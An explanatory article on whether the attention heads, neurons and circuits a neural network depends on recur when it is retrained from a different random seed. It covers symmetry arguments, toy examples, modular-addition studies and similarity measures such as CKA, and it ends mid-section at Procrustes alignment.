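# Functional importance and seed stability: can the parts a neural network relies on differ from one training run to the next?

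## What would it mean for an important part of a network to be unstable across seeds?

A neural network is a large collection of numbers, called weights, which start out random and which training adjusts step by step until the network does some task well. Two teams can therefore use the same design (the architecture), data and settings, start from different random numbers, and finish with networks that perform about equally well but have different weights. The two networks could still contain parts that do the same things. Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, ask whether two such networks would have the same attention heads, the parts of a language model that move information from one word to another. If the networks share only some heads, we can also ask whether the shared ones include the heads that each network depends on most.

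Claims about how language models do something usually rest on the study of one trained network. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) treats that network as a sample from a population of possible networks. If the parts that matter most in it are missing from others trained in the same way, the claim may hold only for that network, and a safety check built on those parts may fail after the model is retrained.

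### What a seed fixes

Computers generate "random" numbers from a starting number, the seed, and the same seed gives the same sequence every time. In machine learning, the seed typically determines the initial weights (Bethard, 2022, *We need to talk about random seeds*) and often the order of the training data. It determined both in the language models that van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) trained for *PolyPythias*. Their software also shuffles documents before packing them into sequences of fixed length, so runs with different seeds trained on the same documents split at different points.

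A run is one trained network, and runs of the same recipe differ only in their seed. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, assume that changing the seed is the smallest possible change to a network. If so, the similarity between these runs is a rough upper limit on the similarity between networks that differ in larger ways, and a part that disappears when only the seed changes is unlikely to appear in a different architecture.

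### Heads, neurons, circuits and ablation

The language models discussed here are transformers. A transformer processes text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector, a list of numbers, for each token. This vector is called the residual stream, and each layer reads from it and adds its result back. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as the sum of the token's starting vector and everything the layers so far have added. The vector has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

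An attention head moves information between tokens. Its work has two separable parts: how much each token draws from each other token, and what the head copies when it does. Write $X$ for the matrix whose rows are the residual-stream vectors. A layer of $h$ heads, each of width $d_h$, computes

$$\mathrm{MHA}(X)=\sum_{i=1}^{h}\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{XW_{Q,i}\,(XW_{K,i})^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_h}}\right)XW_{V,i}W_{O,i}.$$

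The softmax factor is a table of weights called the attention pattern, and each of its rows sums to one. The matrices $W_Q$ and $W_K$ produce this table, while $W_V$ and $W_O$ determine what information the head moves and how it enters the residual stream at its destination. GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model whose architecture researchers often retrain for studies of this kind, has 12 layers with 12 heads each.

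Feed-forward layers sit between the attention layers and process each token separately. Their units are called neurons. A neuron takes a weighted sum of the incoming vector's entries and applies a fixed nonlinear function to get a single number, its activation. It then adds a fixed vector, scaled by the activation, to the stream.

Heads and neurons are components, parts that researchers can study or remove one at a time. A circuit is a larger unit, which *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) defines as a subgraph of the network, consisting of a set of features and the weights that connect them. A feature is a direction in the space of a layer's activations, and is often a single neuron. In transformers, researchers often describe a circuit as a list of heads and what each contributes to a task.

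Researchers test how important a component is by ablating it. They replace its contribution with zero or a typical value, such as its average, and measure how much this damages the network's output. The result depends on the measure of damage and the inputs used. For example, an attention head that helps close brackets will seem unimportant on text without brackets.

### Why "layer 3, head 5" names nothing in another run

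A head's number within its layer only records where its weights are stored. The formula above adds up the heads' outputs, and a sum does not depend on the order of its terms. Swapping head 2's four matrices with head 5's therefore leaves the layer's function unchanged, as Li and Shen (2026) explain in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*. The neurons of a feed-forward layer can be swapped in the same way. Twelve heads allow 12! = 479,001,600 orderings, and over the twelve layers of GPT-2 small that makes about $10^{104}$ arrangements, all with the same function. Nothing in standard training favours one slot over another, since every head's initial weights are drawn from the same distribution. The layer number does carry some meaning, because a head can use only what earlier layers have written.

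The raw weights do not identify a head any better. If we multiply $W_V$ by any invertible matrix and $W_O$ by its inverse, the product that enters the formula stays the same. Elhage and colleagues point out that we can even rotate the whole residual stream without changing what the network computes, as long as we also rotate every matrix that reads from or writes to it. We therefore have to match heads between runs by what they do.

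Heads are still not arbitrary units. *Interfaces and Modules* (2026) points out that exchanging whole heads preserves the attention function, but exchanging a single coordinate between two heads generally does not. *Equivariant Neural Functional Networks for Transformers* (2024) proves a stronger result. Let $A_i$ be the product of $W_Q$ and $W_K$ that determines head $i$'s attention pattern, and let $B_i$ be the product of its $W_V$ and $W_O$. If the $A_i$ all differ, the heads' outputs can cancel to zero on every possible input only if every $B_i$ is zero. Two attention layers that agree on every possible input must therefore contain the same heads in some order, leaving aside duplicates and heads whose output is always zero.

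The theorem's condition is too demanding to establish that separately trained networks share heads. Two trained runs never agree exactly, and training constrains them only on real text, a tiny part of all the matrices one could feed in. The theorem also concerns one layer, whereas two whole networks can reach similar outputs through layers that differ. If heads do vary across seeds, it is because trained runs don't meet the theorem's condition.

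### The universality hypothesis

The universality hypothesis is the idea that separately trained networks converge on the same parts. Olah and colleagues proposed it as the last of three claims about neural networks: "Analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks." They called all three claims deliberately speculative and compared them to three claims Theodor Schwann made about cells in 1839, the third of which turned out to be badly wrong. They described their evidence for universality as anecdotal. They had noticed a couple of simple visual features, such as curve detectors, in several image-recognition networks.

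They said that if the hypothesis held in its strongest sense, researchers could compile a kind of periodic table of features and consult it for each new network. If it mostly failed, researchers would have to focus on a few socially important models and hope that these stopped changing every year. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) applies the idea to language models, where the rough counterpart of a shared visual feature is a head with the same attention pattern in different models.

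*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) distinguishes two versions of the universality hypothesis. Strong universality holds that the same features and circuits arise in all models trained in similar ways. Weak universality holds that common principles exist, but that each model implements them through its own, somewhat arbitrary set of features and circuits.

If the strong form were true without exception, every part would recur across runs, including the important ones. The weak form leaves open whether the important parts recur, since it lets details vary without specifying which ones. Some statements of the strong form are harder to classify, such as the one in the review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), which covers only "core" features and circuits. If "core" means important, this is the claim that needs testing. If "core" has no fixed meaning,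 no missing feature could count against the hypothesis, because any of them could be dismissed as not core. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) similarly objects that universality lacks an operational specification, and proposes counting features in two runs as the same if some rotation of the residual stream aligns them.

### Should important parts recur?

There is a natural argument that important parts should be stable across seeds. Training changes each weight according to how the change affects the loss, which measures the network's errors. It therefore heavily shapes a head that does a lot to reduce the loss, while a head with hardly any effect can stay close to its random starting point. Differences between seeds should then appear mostly in the parts that don't matter. *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?* (2018) explicitly hypothesizes that salient neurons contain important information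 about the task and that several models share them. Gurnee and colleagues make a weaker claim, that features and circuits common to many models are likely to be more fundamental and deserve study first.

Some of the work in this tradition builds the expectation that important neurons recur across models into its method. *Identifying and Controlling Important Neurons in Neural Machine Translation* (2018) ranks neurons by how strongly each one correlates with its closest counterpart in other models, and treats the highest-ranked neurons as important. *Mining Program Properties From Neural Networks Trained on Source Code Embeddings* (2021) adopts the same technique and concedes that it relies on a "strong assumption". This is a reasonable way to find neurons worth examining, but the ranking by itself can't show that important neurons recur, because it already uses recurrence as the measure of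 importance. A test would have to measure the two independently, using ablation within one run for importance and a comparison between runs for seed stability.

The same facts about training can also lead us to expect that important parts will differ between runs. The loss depends on the output that all the parts produce together, so training doesn't reward a particular head for doing a particular job. If a layer has to push the output towards some word by ten units, one head can supply all ten or two heads can supply five each, and the loss is the same. A head that supplies all ten in one run may be indispensable there, yet have no close counterpart in a run where two heads split the job.

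Research on degeneracy, the fact that many settings of the weights implement one function, supports this view less than it seems to. *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) presents degeneracy as a central problem for reverse-engineering networks. *Learning reveals invisible structure in low-rank RNNs* (2026), which concerns recurrent networks (an architecture that processes a sequence one step at a time), separates the connectivity that determines output and loss from connectivity that affects neither. Two networks can differ in this invisible connectivity and behave identically until further training makes their behavior differ. Someone who expects important parts to recur across seeds would accept this, because the differences don't affect the current output. Evidence against recurrence would have to show that networks can also differ in how they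 divide the work that does affect the output.

The disagreement seems to come down to whether a head that is hard to change in one trained network will also appear in networks from other runs. Almost any change to such a head would hurt performance, but only given the rest of that network, which differs in another run. Whether the head appears there too depends on how many good overall arrangements exist and how readily training finds each of them, which is an empirical question.

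If training pressure determines the important components, they should be more stable across seeds than the others. If it acts only on the network as a whole, we would expect no particular link between importance and stability. Neither possibility explains why important components would be *less* stable than their neighbours, as Bali and colleagues report for heads in the deeper layers of small language models.

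### Function, algorithm and component

"Does it recur?" can mean several things. Gurnee and colleagues, following the neuroscientist David Marr's levels of analysis, distinguish universality of function (the same outputs for the same inputs), algorithm (the same computational steps) and implementation (individual components that do the same specialised job). They add a fourth level, representation, which is whether two networks hold the same information, such as a token's position in the text.

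One of their examples is a transformer that sorts strings. If two runs both return the strings in the right order, the function recurs. The runs may still use different algorithms. One might count, for each string, how many others come before it, while the other repeatedly picks out the smallest remaining string. Or both runs might count, with a single head doing the counting in one and three heads sharing it in the other, so that the same algorithm runs on different components. Weak universality is, roughly, recurrence of the algorithm, and strong universality requires the components to recur too.

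Two networks can be more or less similar in function. If each answers 70% of a set of questions correctly, they may give the same answer on as few as 40% of them, which happens when they never err on the same question. For language models, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, use a finer measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the probabilities that two runs assign to the next token. It is zero when the probabilities are identical and grows as they move apart. If two runs behave differently on the task at hand, that alone may explain a difference in their parts.

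Finding the same head in every run also doesn't show that the circuit around it recurs, since another run may connect that head to different parts. Trott lists five ways circuits in two models might correspond. They might meet the same functional definition, sit at a similar depth, emerge at a similar point in training, interact with other components in similar ways, or occupy a similar region of weight space. A head that attends to the previous token could meet the functional definition in every run but be in layer 2 of one network and layer 5 of another. Researchers would count that head as stable if they searched the whole network for its counterpart, but not if they searched only layer 2.

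## How can a part be indispensable in one run and missing from the next?

A linear network with two inputs and two hidden units is enough to show that this can happen. Its task is to copy its inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, to its outputs. The inputs are uncorrelated, each with mean zero and variance 1. Each hidden unit is a weighted sum of the inputs, and each output is a weighted sum of the hidden units.

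In run A, the hidden units are simply $x_1$ and $x_2$. In run B they are

$$h_1=\frac{x_1+x_2}{\sqrt2},\qquad h_2=\frac{x_2-x_1}{\sqrt2},$$

which are the same axes turned by 45 degrees. Run B recovers the inputs as $x_1=(h_1-h_2)/\sqrt2$ and $x_2=(h_1+h_2)/\sqrt2$, so both runs copy perfectly.

We ablate one unit at a time by setting it to zero. In run A, ablating the first unit makes the first output zero, and the average squared error, summed over both outputs, rises from 0 to 1. In run B, ablating $h_1$ puts each output off by $h_1/\sqrt2$, and the error again rises to 1. Ablating the other unit instead gives the same error in each run. A network that always outputs zero has an error of 2, so every unit accounts for half of its run's performance. Yet run B contains no copy of either unit in run A, because the correlation between any unit of A and any unit of B, ignoring sign, is only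 $1/\sqrt2\approx0.71$.

The mismatch grows with size. Suppose 512 hidden units copy 512 inputs, and run B's axes are randomly rotated relative to run A's. The correlation between a unit of A and a unit of B is then one entry of the rotation matrix, typically about $1/\sqrt{512}\approx0.04$. A unit's best match in the other run is typically about 0.14 (the usual estimate, $\sqrt{2\ln n/n}$, gives 0.16, which is slightly too high). Removing a unit still adds exactly 1 to the error, but now out of 512, so perfect copying needs every unit even though each unit contributes little. The two sets of units span the same space, so each unit of A is an exact weighted sum of the units of B.

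Training can produce such pairs. Suppose we use plain gradient descent and draw each layer's starting weights from a normal distribution. If we rotate the hidden units of the starting network, every training step rotates with them, and the run ends at the rotated solution. The rotated start is as likely as the original under the normal distribution, so every rotation of the solution is equally likely.

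The example shows that a unit can be important in one run without recurring in another. It doesn't show that important units recur less than others, since all the units in it are equally important. If we instead give the inputs variances of 1.9 and 0.1, the first unit of run A becomes far more important than the second. Its correlation with each unit of run B is 0.97, while the second unit's reaches only 0.22. The more important unit therefore has the better match, even though the two units of run B are equally important.

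*Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) works out the full set of solutions for two-layer linear networks. As with $W_V$ and $W_O$ inside an attention head, we can multiply the first layer's weights by any invertible matrix and the second layer's by its inverse without changing the output. The matrix can stretch and skew the hidden-layer vectors as well as rotate them. On a task about items in a hierarchy, the paper presents a perfect solution in which the items' hidden-layer vectors form the shape of an elephant.

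Braun and colleagues prove that solutions with the smallest possible weights all share one table of similarities between inputs, as measured in the hidden layer, and differ only by rotations and reflections. Runs A and B are both solutions of this kind, so a penalty on large weights would not favour one over the other. Robustness to noise in the weights also singles out solutions that share a similarity table. It makes the hidden layers of two runs alike as wholes, but it doesn't line up their individual units. The next section discusses a rotation that researchers have found between runs of Pythia, a family of language models.

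### What fixes the axes

Nonlinear functions remove most of this freedom. Many networks apply ReLU, a function that turns negative numbers into zero, to each neuron separately. If $x_1=1$ and $x_2=-1$, applying ReLU to their sum gives 0, but applying it to each and then adding gives 1. Rotating the neurons before the ReLU therefore changes what the network computes. Braun and colleagues list changes that preserve a ReLU network's output, none of which blends different neurons. Besides reordering neurons, we can scale a neuron's incoming weights up and its outgoing weights down by the same factor, add neurons whose outgoing weights are zero, or duplicate a neuron and halve the outgoing weights of both copies.

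Those changes preserve the output exactly on every input, but two runs only need to perform about equally well on real data. Braun and colleagues trained a ReLU network with 1,024 hidden neurons to recognise handwritten digits. They then altered it until its hidden activations for 1,024 images resembled a picture of two elephants, without changing its predicted label for any training image. They did this by deliberate optimisation, so the result shows that very different solutions exist, but not that changing the seed leads to them. Their analysis makes no assumption about the training algorithm.

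The optimiser also matters. Adam, which is used to train most language models, scales each weight's step by that weight's own history of gradients. The size of a step then depends on the choice of axes, so the argument that every rotation is equally likely no longer holds. We should expect real networks to fall somewhere between freely rotated units and units that match one to one across runs.

### The same role in a different layer

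Rotation blends units together. A role can also stay intact and move to a component in another layer.

Musat, Pimentel and colleagues (2026), in *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks*, study this in a transformer with three layers, one attention head per layer and no feed-forward layers. Each input, such as "a b, c d, e f, g h, c", contains four pairs of tokens and then a query. The network must predict the query's partner, here "d". The researchers keep changing the vectors that represent the tokens, so the network can't memorise the pairs and has to look up the answer in the input.

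The solution, called an induction circuit, requires two heads in different layers. The earlier head marks each token with the token before it, so "d" is marked as following "c". The later head, at the query, finds the token marked as following "c" and copies that token to the output. In a three-layer network, the two heads can be in layers 1 and 2, 1 and 3, or 2 and 3. The head in layer 1 is therefore essential to the first two circuits and has no role in the third.

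Musat and colleagues prove that, in a simplified transformer, training that starts within a certain small space of weights never leaves it (on average over the data). For the three circuits, seven numbers are enough:

- two for how strongly the heads in layers 1 and 2 attend to the previous token
- three for the links by which a later head matches what an earlier one wrote (1→2, 1→3 and 2→3)
- two for how strongly the output reads from layers 2 and 3

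They trained the network from several thousand seeds and projected the weights back onto these seven directions after every step. For each seed, they drew the starting strengths of the 1→2 and 2→3 links at random between 0 and 0.6 and set the other five numbers to zero.

To see which circuit a trained network had learned, they built three reduced versions of the network, each keeping only the numbers belonging to one circuit. They measured the prediction error of all three on the same batch of examples and named the circuit with the lowest error the winner. This test picks a single winner even when a network combines two circuits, so the circuit that works best alone may not be the only one the network needs.

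Each circuit won for some starting strengths, but the strength of its own links only partly explains when it won. The circuit in layers 2 and 3 tends to win when the 2→3 link starts strong. The circuit in layers 1 and 3 seems more likely to win when the 1→2 link starts strong, even though it doesn't use that link. The circuit in layers 1 and 2 seems to need a strong start for both its own link and the 2→3 link, which belongs to a competing circuit.

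Musat and colleagues attribute this to how the circuits share layers. The two that start in layer 1 use its head in the same way, so they can grow together. The circuit in layers 2 and 3 needs the same layers for different jobs. A strong 2→3 link may therefore strengthen that circuit enough to suppress the one in layers 1 and 3, so that the one in layers 1 and 2 becomes dominant. Their plots of 12 seeds during training appear to support this. The boundaries between the circuit in layers 2 and 3 and either of the others are sharp, so near them a slight change in starting strength changes which heads do the job.

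This is the clearest case of an important head losing its role because of the starting weights, but the setting is artificial. The proof covers only a small space of weights, and ordinary networks, whose seeds set every weight, start outside it. All of these networks also contain a head that attends to the previous token, so we would count that head as stable if we searched every layer for it.

It is less clear how much of the starting point survives ordinary training. In *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) varied the overall size of the starting weights in an image classifier. With plain gradient descent on small batches and a low learning rate, test accuracy fell from 85.0% with the smallest starting weights to 58.6% with the largest, although every network fitted over 99.5% of its training data. With Adam and two related optimisers, the gap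 was only 4 to 5 percentage points, and a well-tuned version of gradient descent removed it. But the study measured accuracy, and training could erase the effect of the weights' size on accuracy while preserving the division of labour that the seed made more likely.

Language models appear to keep some trace of their seed. Li, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Are Born Biased*, show that untrained transformers already favour particular tokens. With one seed, a model with 1.2 billion weights favoured the same token at all three input lengths they tried, and with another seed it favoured a different token. They report that these biases survive training well enough to tell apart two models that differ only in seed. This result doesn't show whether the seed also has a lasting effect on which heads matter.

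### One job, several components

When one head does a job alone in run A and two heads share it in run B, how they split it matters. If each makes half the contribution on every input, both match the head in A perfectly, because correlation ignores scale. Removing one of them loses only half the contribution, so the squared error is a quarter of what removing the head in A would cause. The part therefore recurs in run B, but it is less important there. Braun and colleagues' duplicated neuron is an exact example.

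Now suppose the heads in run B divide the inputs instead, so that each makes the full contribution on its share and none on the rest. If the contributions average zero and $k$ heads take equal shares of the inputs, each head's correlation with the single head in A is $1/\sqrt{k}$, or 0.71 for two heads and 0.32 for ten. Removing the head in A eliminates the whole contribution, while removing one of ten heads in B eliminates a tenth of it. The head in A is therefore indispensable and has no close counterpart in B, although the ten heads together do exactly what it does. In real networks, removing a head may have less effect than these figures suggest, because other components can make up for the loss. The section on ablation examines this effect.

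Musat and colleagues found uneven divisions of this kind in two five-layer transformers trained on a harder task, which requires two lookups in a row. They removed directions in the weights, one at a time, until the error became too large. In each network, four of the remaining directions formed the expected circuit, and the rest were helpers. One network had three helpers, and removing them lowered the reduced circuit's accuracy from 92.2% to 59.4%. The other had one helper, and removing it lowered accuracy from 84.4% to 71.9%. The main circuits were also in different layers (1, 3 and 4 in one network, 1, 2 and 3 in the other). Musat and colleagues did not set up these two networks to compare seeds, so something other than the seed may have caused the differences.

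### Interchangeable features

Chughtai and colleagues give an example in which different seeds lead to different features. Their main task uses the 120 ways of reordering five objects. The network receives two reorderings, $a$ and $b$, and has to output the single reordering, $ab$, that combines them.

They argue that the networks solve this with matrices. A *representation*, in the mathematical sense, assigns a matrix $\rho(a)$ to each reordering $a$, so that multiplying matrices corresponds to combining reorderings. According to their account, a network looks up $\rho(a)$ and $\rho(b)$, multiplies them to get $\rho(ab)$, and scores each possible answer $c$ by

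$$\operatorname{tr}\!\left(\rho(ab)\,\rho(c^{-1})\right),$$

where the trace, tr, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. For the right answer, the product is the identity matrix, whose trace is the largest possible.

Six basic representations are useful here. One, called sign, only records whether a reordering takes an even or odd number of swaps, so by itself it leaves 60 answers tied. The other five give every reordering its own matrix, between 4×4 and 6×6, so any one of them can solve the whole task alone.

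The network that Chughtai and colleagues examined most closely had learned the sign representation and a 4×4 representation called standard. They ablated each one by removing the matching directions from the neurons' activations. Ablating standard raised the loss from 0.00000238 to 7.55, worse than guessing at random (about 4.8), while ablating sign raised it only to 0.0009.

Across 50 seeds, sign and standard were the most common representations. Three others appeared less often, and the 6×6 representation never appeared. Most networks learned two representations, but some learned more. Standard was indispensable in the examined network, yet some networks trained from other seeds did not learn it. Sign appeared consistently and early in training, although the examined network could nearly do without it.

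This comparison covers only two features, with ablations from one network, so it can't establish a general rule. But it suggests how more important features could recur less often. Every successful network needs at least one of the five larger representations, and whichever one it learns becomes essential. With five candidates, the essential one can easily change from seed to seed.

The matrix account is disputed. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, cite work by Stander and colleagues, who studied networks trained on reorderings under identical conditions and concluded that they use cosets, which are equal-sized blocks of a group's elements, instead of multiplying matrices. The finding that seeds differ probably still holds. Chughtai and colleagues identified the representations by comparing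 the networks' outputs with the pattern each representation would produce, and that comparison doesn't depend on how the networks compute their outputs.

### The dispute over modular addition

A similar argument concerns modular addition, which is addition on a clock face. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small networks to add on a clock with $p=59$ hours. The networks place each number $a$ on a circle at the angle $w_k a$, where $w_k=2\pi k/p$. The whole number $k$, called the frequency, determines how many times the numbers 0 to 58 wind around the circle. Networks typically use several circles with different frequencies.

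Earlier work had found what Zhong and colleagues call the Clock algorithm. It adds the two angles and gives each possible answer $c$ the score $\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$. They discovered another algorithm, which they named Pizza. It takes the midpoint between the two points on the circle. The direction of the midpoint from the centre reveals the sum, but its distance from the centre depends on how far apart $a$ and $b$ are. The score becomes

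$$\left|\cos\!\left(\tfrac{w_k(a-b)}{2}\right)\right|\cos\!\left(w_k(a+b-c)\right).$$

If $a$ and $b$ lie on nearly opposite sides of the circle, their midpoint is close to the centre and every answer scores close to zero. A Pizza network needs other circles, with other frequencies, to handle those inputs.

Zhong and colleagues found Pizza in a network whose attention they had fixed to be uniform. When they isolated one circle at a time, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the network's scores, compared with about 75% for the Clock formula. This network got 32.8% of sums right with one circle and 91.4% with three. A network with ordinary attention behaved like Clock and got every sum right with three circles.

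These two networks differ in architecture, so we can learn little about seeds by comparing them. But Zhong and colleagues report that small changes to the starting weights can also change the algorithm a network learns, and that some networks run several imperfect copies of Pizza in parallel.

McCracken and colleagues reply that Clock and Pizza are two versions of one more abstract algorithm. In both, a neuron's input follows a single-frequency wave as we vary one of the numbers. If we renumber the clock by stepping around it at the right stride, the wave completes exactly one cycle, and neurons from the two kinds of network look much the same. Each neuron is then active for a block of neighbouring numbers, which narrows down the answer. Neurons with other frequencies narrow it down in other ways, until one answer has the highest score.

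They compare this to the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders. For example, the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 4 when divided by 13 is 17. They also prove that a few randomly chosen frequencies are usually enough, and that the number needed grows only with the logarithm of the clock's size. For a 59-hour clock, their formula implies that five random frequencies have at least a 90% chance of putting the right answer ahead of all others by at least a tenth of the right answer's score. The number of frequencies in their trained networks did grow roughly logarithmically, over clock sizes spanning several orders of magnitude.

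That successful prediction is the best reason to accept the shared description. But the description leaves out a difference that matters for ablation. If we remove all but one circle, a Pizza network fails on pairs of inputs that are certain distances apart, while a Clock network does not. Whether the two count as the same algorithm depends on what we want to predict.

Frequencies should vary between seeds on either account, and we can use symmetry to calculate how much. If we multiply every number by 2 on a 59-hour clock, all correct sums stay correct, but each frequency turns into another one. With the right multiplier, any of the 29 distinct frequencies can be turned into any other. The starting weights and the random choice of training examples treat all the numbers alike, so every frequency has the same chance of being learned. Two runs that use three frequencies each will have $9/29\approx0.3$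 frequencies in common on average, so at least two thirds of such pairs share none. In these networks, a circle that one run relies on is normally missing from the next.

A frequency can be indispensable in one run and missing from the next only if the network learns just a few of the available frequencies. Networks with one hidden layer and no trainable vectors for the numbers learn every available frequency, McCracken and colleagues note, so none can be missing from a run.

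There is no such mathematical check for language models, and comparing lists of components is a poor substitute. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted circuits with different connections from the same trained model and found them functionally interchangeable. Two runs that produce different circuits may therefore still use the same algorithm.

### What the runs still share

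In most of these cases, a shared mechanism remains, but a comparison of individual components can miss it.

| What differs between the runs | What they still share | How to find it |
|---|---|---|
| The axes within a layer | The space that the units span | Compare whole layers and allow for a rotation |
| The layer in which a role sits | The role and the steps of the circuit | Search every layer for the same behaviour |
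| How components divide a job | Their combined contribution | Add up the components' outputs before comparing |
| Which interchangeable features the network learns | The general method | Compare after relabelling, or describe the method without naming the features |
| The algorithm | The overall behaviour and perhaps some steps | Match individual steps, where any recur |

Two runs have the least in common when they learn different algorithms, though even the Clock and Pizza algorithms both start by placing numbers on circles. Someone who wants to reuse a finding on a retrained model only needs to locate the head again if it has moved between layers. If the network has learned another feature or algorithm, a monitor or edit built around the old one won't work, because the part it targets is missing. A low best-match score can occur in every case in the table, so it doesn't show which one applies.

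## How do we tell whether two runs contain the same part?

A best-match score depends on what we record about each component, the formula we use to compare two records, and which components of the other run we consider as candidates. The score means little until we know what unrelated components would score.

### Attention patterns

Bali and colleagues record each head's attention pattern. They run the same prompts through both networks and write each pattern out as one long vector, $a_i(p)$ for head $i$ of the first run on prompt $p$ and $b_j(p)$ for head $j$ of the second. They take the cosine between the two vectors, average it over the set of prompts $P$, and keep the best candidate:

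$$s_i=\max_j\;\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p\in P}\frac{a_i(p)\cdot b_j(p)}{\lVert a_i(p)\rVert\,\lVert b_j(p)\rVert}.$$

A head's stability is the average of $s_i$ over all the other runs. In the main version the candidates are the heads in the same layer, and in a second version they are all the heads in the network.

This score leaves out $W_V$ and $W_O$, so it doesn't measure what a head copies. Two heads that always attend to the previous token score 1 even if one copies the token's identity and the other its position. Several heads in one run can also have the same best match in the other run.

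The scale is harder to read than it looks. Attention weights can't be negative, so the cosine can't fall below zero. In GPT-style models a token can attend only to itself and to earlier tokens, which forces some agreement. Take one head that always attends to the previous token and another that always attends to the first token. On a prompt of $T$ tokens, each pattern has $T$ rows with a single 1 in each, so each vector has length $\sqrt T$. In row 1 both heads attend to the first token, because nothing else is available. In row 2 the previous token is the first token, so they agree again. They disagree in every later row, and the cosine is

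$$\frac{2}{\sqrt T\,\sqrt T}=\frac2T.$$

That is 0.67 at 3 tokens, 0.4 at 5 and 0.04 at 50.

Heads with diffuse attention score higher still. A head that attends equally to every available token has a cosine of $\sqrt{H_T/T}$ with any head that puts all its weight on one token per row, whichever tokens the second head attends to. Here $H_T=1+\tfrac12+\dots+\tfrac1T$, so the cosine is 0.68 at 5 tokens and 0.30 at 50.

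Bali and colleagues found that stability falls sharply as prompts grow from 5 to 50 tokens. They attribute the fall to more variable interactions between tokens in longer prompts. The arithmetic above suggests that stability may also fall because heads with different functions look alike on short prompts but not on long ones. Two heads with identical patterns would score 1 at any length. Long prompts are therefore better for telling real matches from false ones, and we can compare two stability scores only if the prompts had similar lengths.

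Taking the maximum over more candidates also raises the score. Suppose each unrelated head has a 10% chance of scoring above 0.8, independently of the others. The chance that at least one does so is 57% with 8 heads, 81% with 16, and almost 100% with 64, which is every head in an eight-layer network with 8 heads per layer. Bali and colleagues got slightly higher scores when they searched all layers, and they attribute this to the larger pool.

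### Neurons and a rotated baseline

Gurnee and colleagues build a chance level into their score for neurons. They record every neuron's activation on 100 million tokens and compute the correlation $\rho_{ij}$ between neuron $i$ of one model and neuron $j$ of another, searching all layers. They then replace the neurons in each layer of the other model with an equal number of random mixtures of those neurons, and search again. The *excess correlation* $e_i$ is the difference between the two best matches, averaged over the other models:

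$$e_i=\operatorname{mean}_m\bigl[\,b_i(m)-c_i(m)\,\bigr],\qquad b_i(m)=\max_j\,\rho_{ij},\qquad c_i(m)=\max_k\,\tilde\rho_{ik}.$$

Here $j$ ranges over the neurons of model $m$, $k$ over the mixtures, and $\tilde\rho_{ik}$ is the correlation between neuron $i$ and mixture $k$. The mixtures are a layer's activations multiplied by a matrix of random Gaussian numbers, which is approximately a rotation.

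Both searches have the same number of candidates, so the size of the pool no longer inflates the result. The subtraction also corrects for activity common throughout a layer. Suppose a neuron's best match in the other run scores 0.6. If the best random mixture scores 0.5, the neuron probably tracks something that much of the layer responds to, and 0.6 is weak evidence of a counterpart. The evidence is much stronger if the best mixture scores only 0.1.

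Because the baseline is subtracted, excess correlation can't be higher than one minus the baseline. A neuron with an exact copy in the other run but a baseline of 0.55 gets 0.45, which is below the 0.5 that Gurnee and colleagues require before they call a neuron universal. (They concede that no threshold is principled.) The score also measures only whether individual neurons match. The large linear networks in the previous section, whose hidden units differed by a random rotation, would have an excess correlation of about zero, although their hidden layers contain exactly the same information. Like the score for heads, excess correlation covers only part of what a component does, since it leaves out the vector that the neuron writes to the residual stream.

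### Whole layers

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) avoids matching components altogether. Let each row of $X$ be a layer's activation vector for one input in the first run, and let $Y$ hold the vectors for the same inputs in the second run, with the average subtracted from every column. The tables $K=XX^\top$ and $L=YY^\top$ then contain the dot product of every pair of inputs, as measured in each run. CKA, in its common linear form, is the cosine between the two tables:

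$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{\langle K,L\rangle}{\lVert K\rVert_F\,\lVert L\rVert_F}=\frac{\lVert X^\top Y\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert_F},$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries.

Rotating a layer's activations doesn't change any dot product, so it doesn't change CKA. The two-unit networks A and B from the previous section have a CKA of 1, even though no unit of A correlates with any unit of B at more than 0.71. CKA is the right measure of whether two layers arrange their inputs in the same way, but it can't show that any particular head or neuron recurs.

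CKA can also be high when most of a layer's directions don't match between runs. Suppose two layers, one from each run, share one direction along which the activations have a variance of 100. Each layer also has 99 directions with a variance of 1, which are unrelated between the runs. With plenty of data, CKA is $100^2/(100^2+99)\approx0.99$, even though the 99 unrelated directions carry about half of each layer's variance. The formula squares the variances, so a few high-variance directions dominate the result.

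Bali and colleagues report that the residual stream is more stable across runs than the attention heads. They measure the stream with CKA and the heads with cosines between attention patterns. These two scores have different chance levels and miss different kinds of differences between runs, so a higher score for the stream doesn't establish that it is more stable.

Procrustes alignment looks for the rotation explicitly. It finds the orthogonal matrix (a rotation, possibly combined with a reflection) that brings one run's activations as close as possible to the other's:

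$$R=\arg\min_{O^\top O=I}\lVert YO-X\rVert_F.$$

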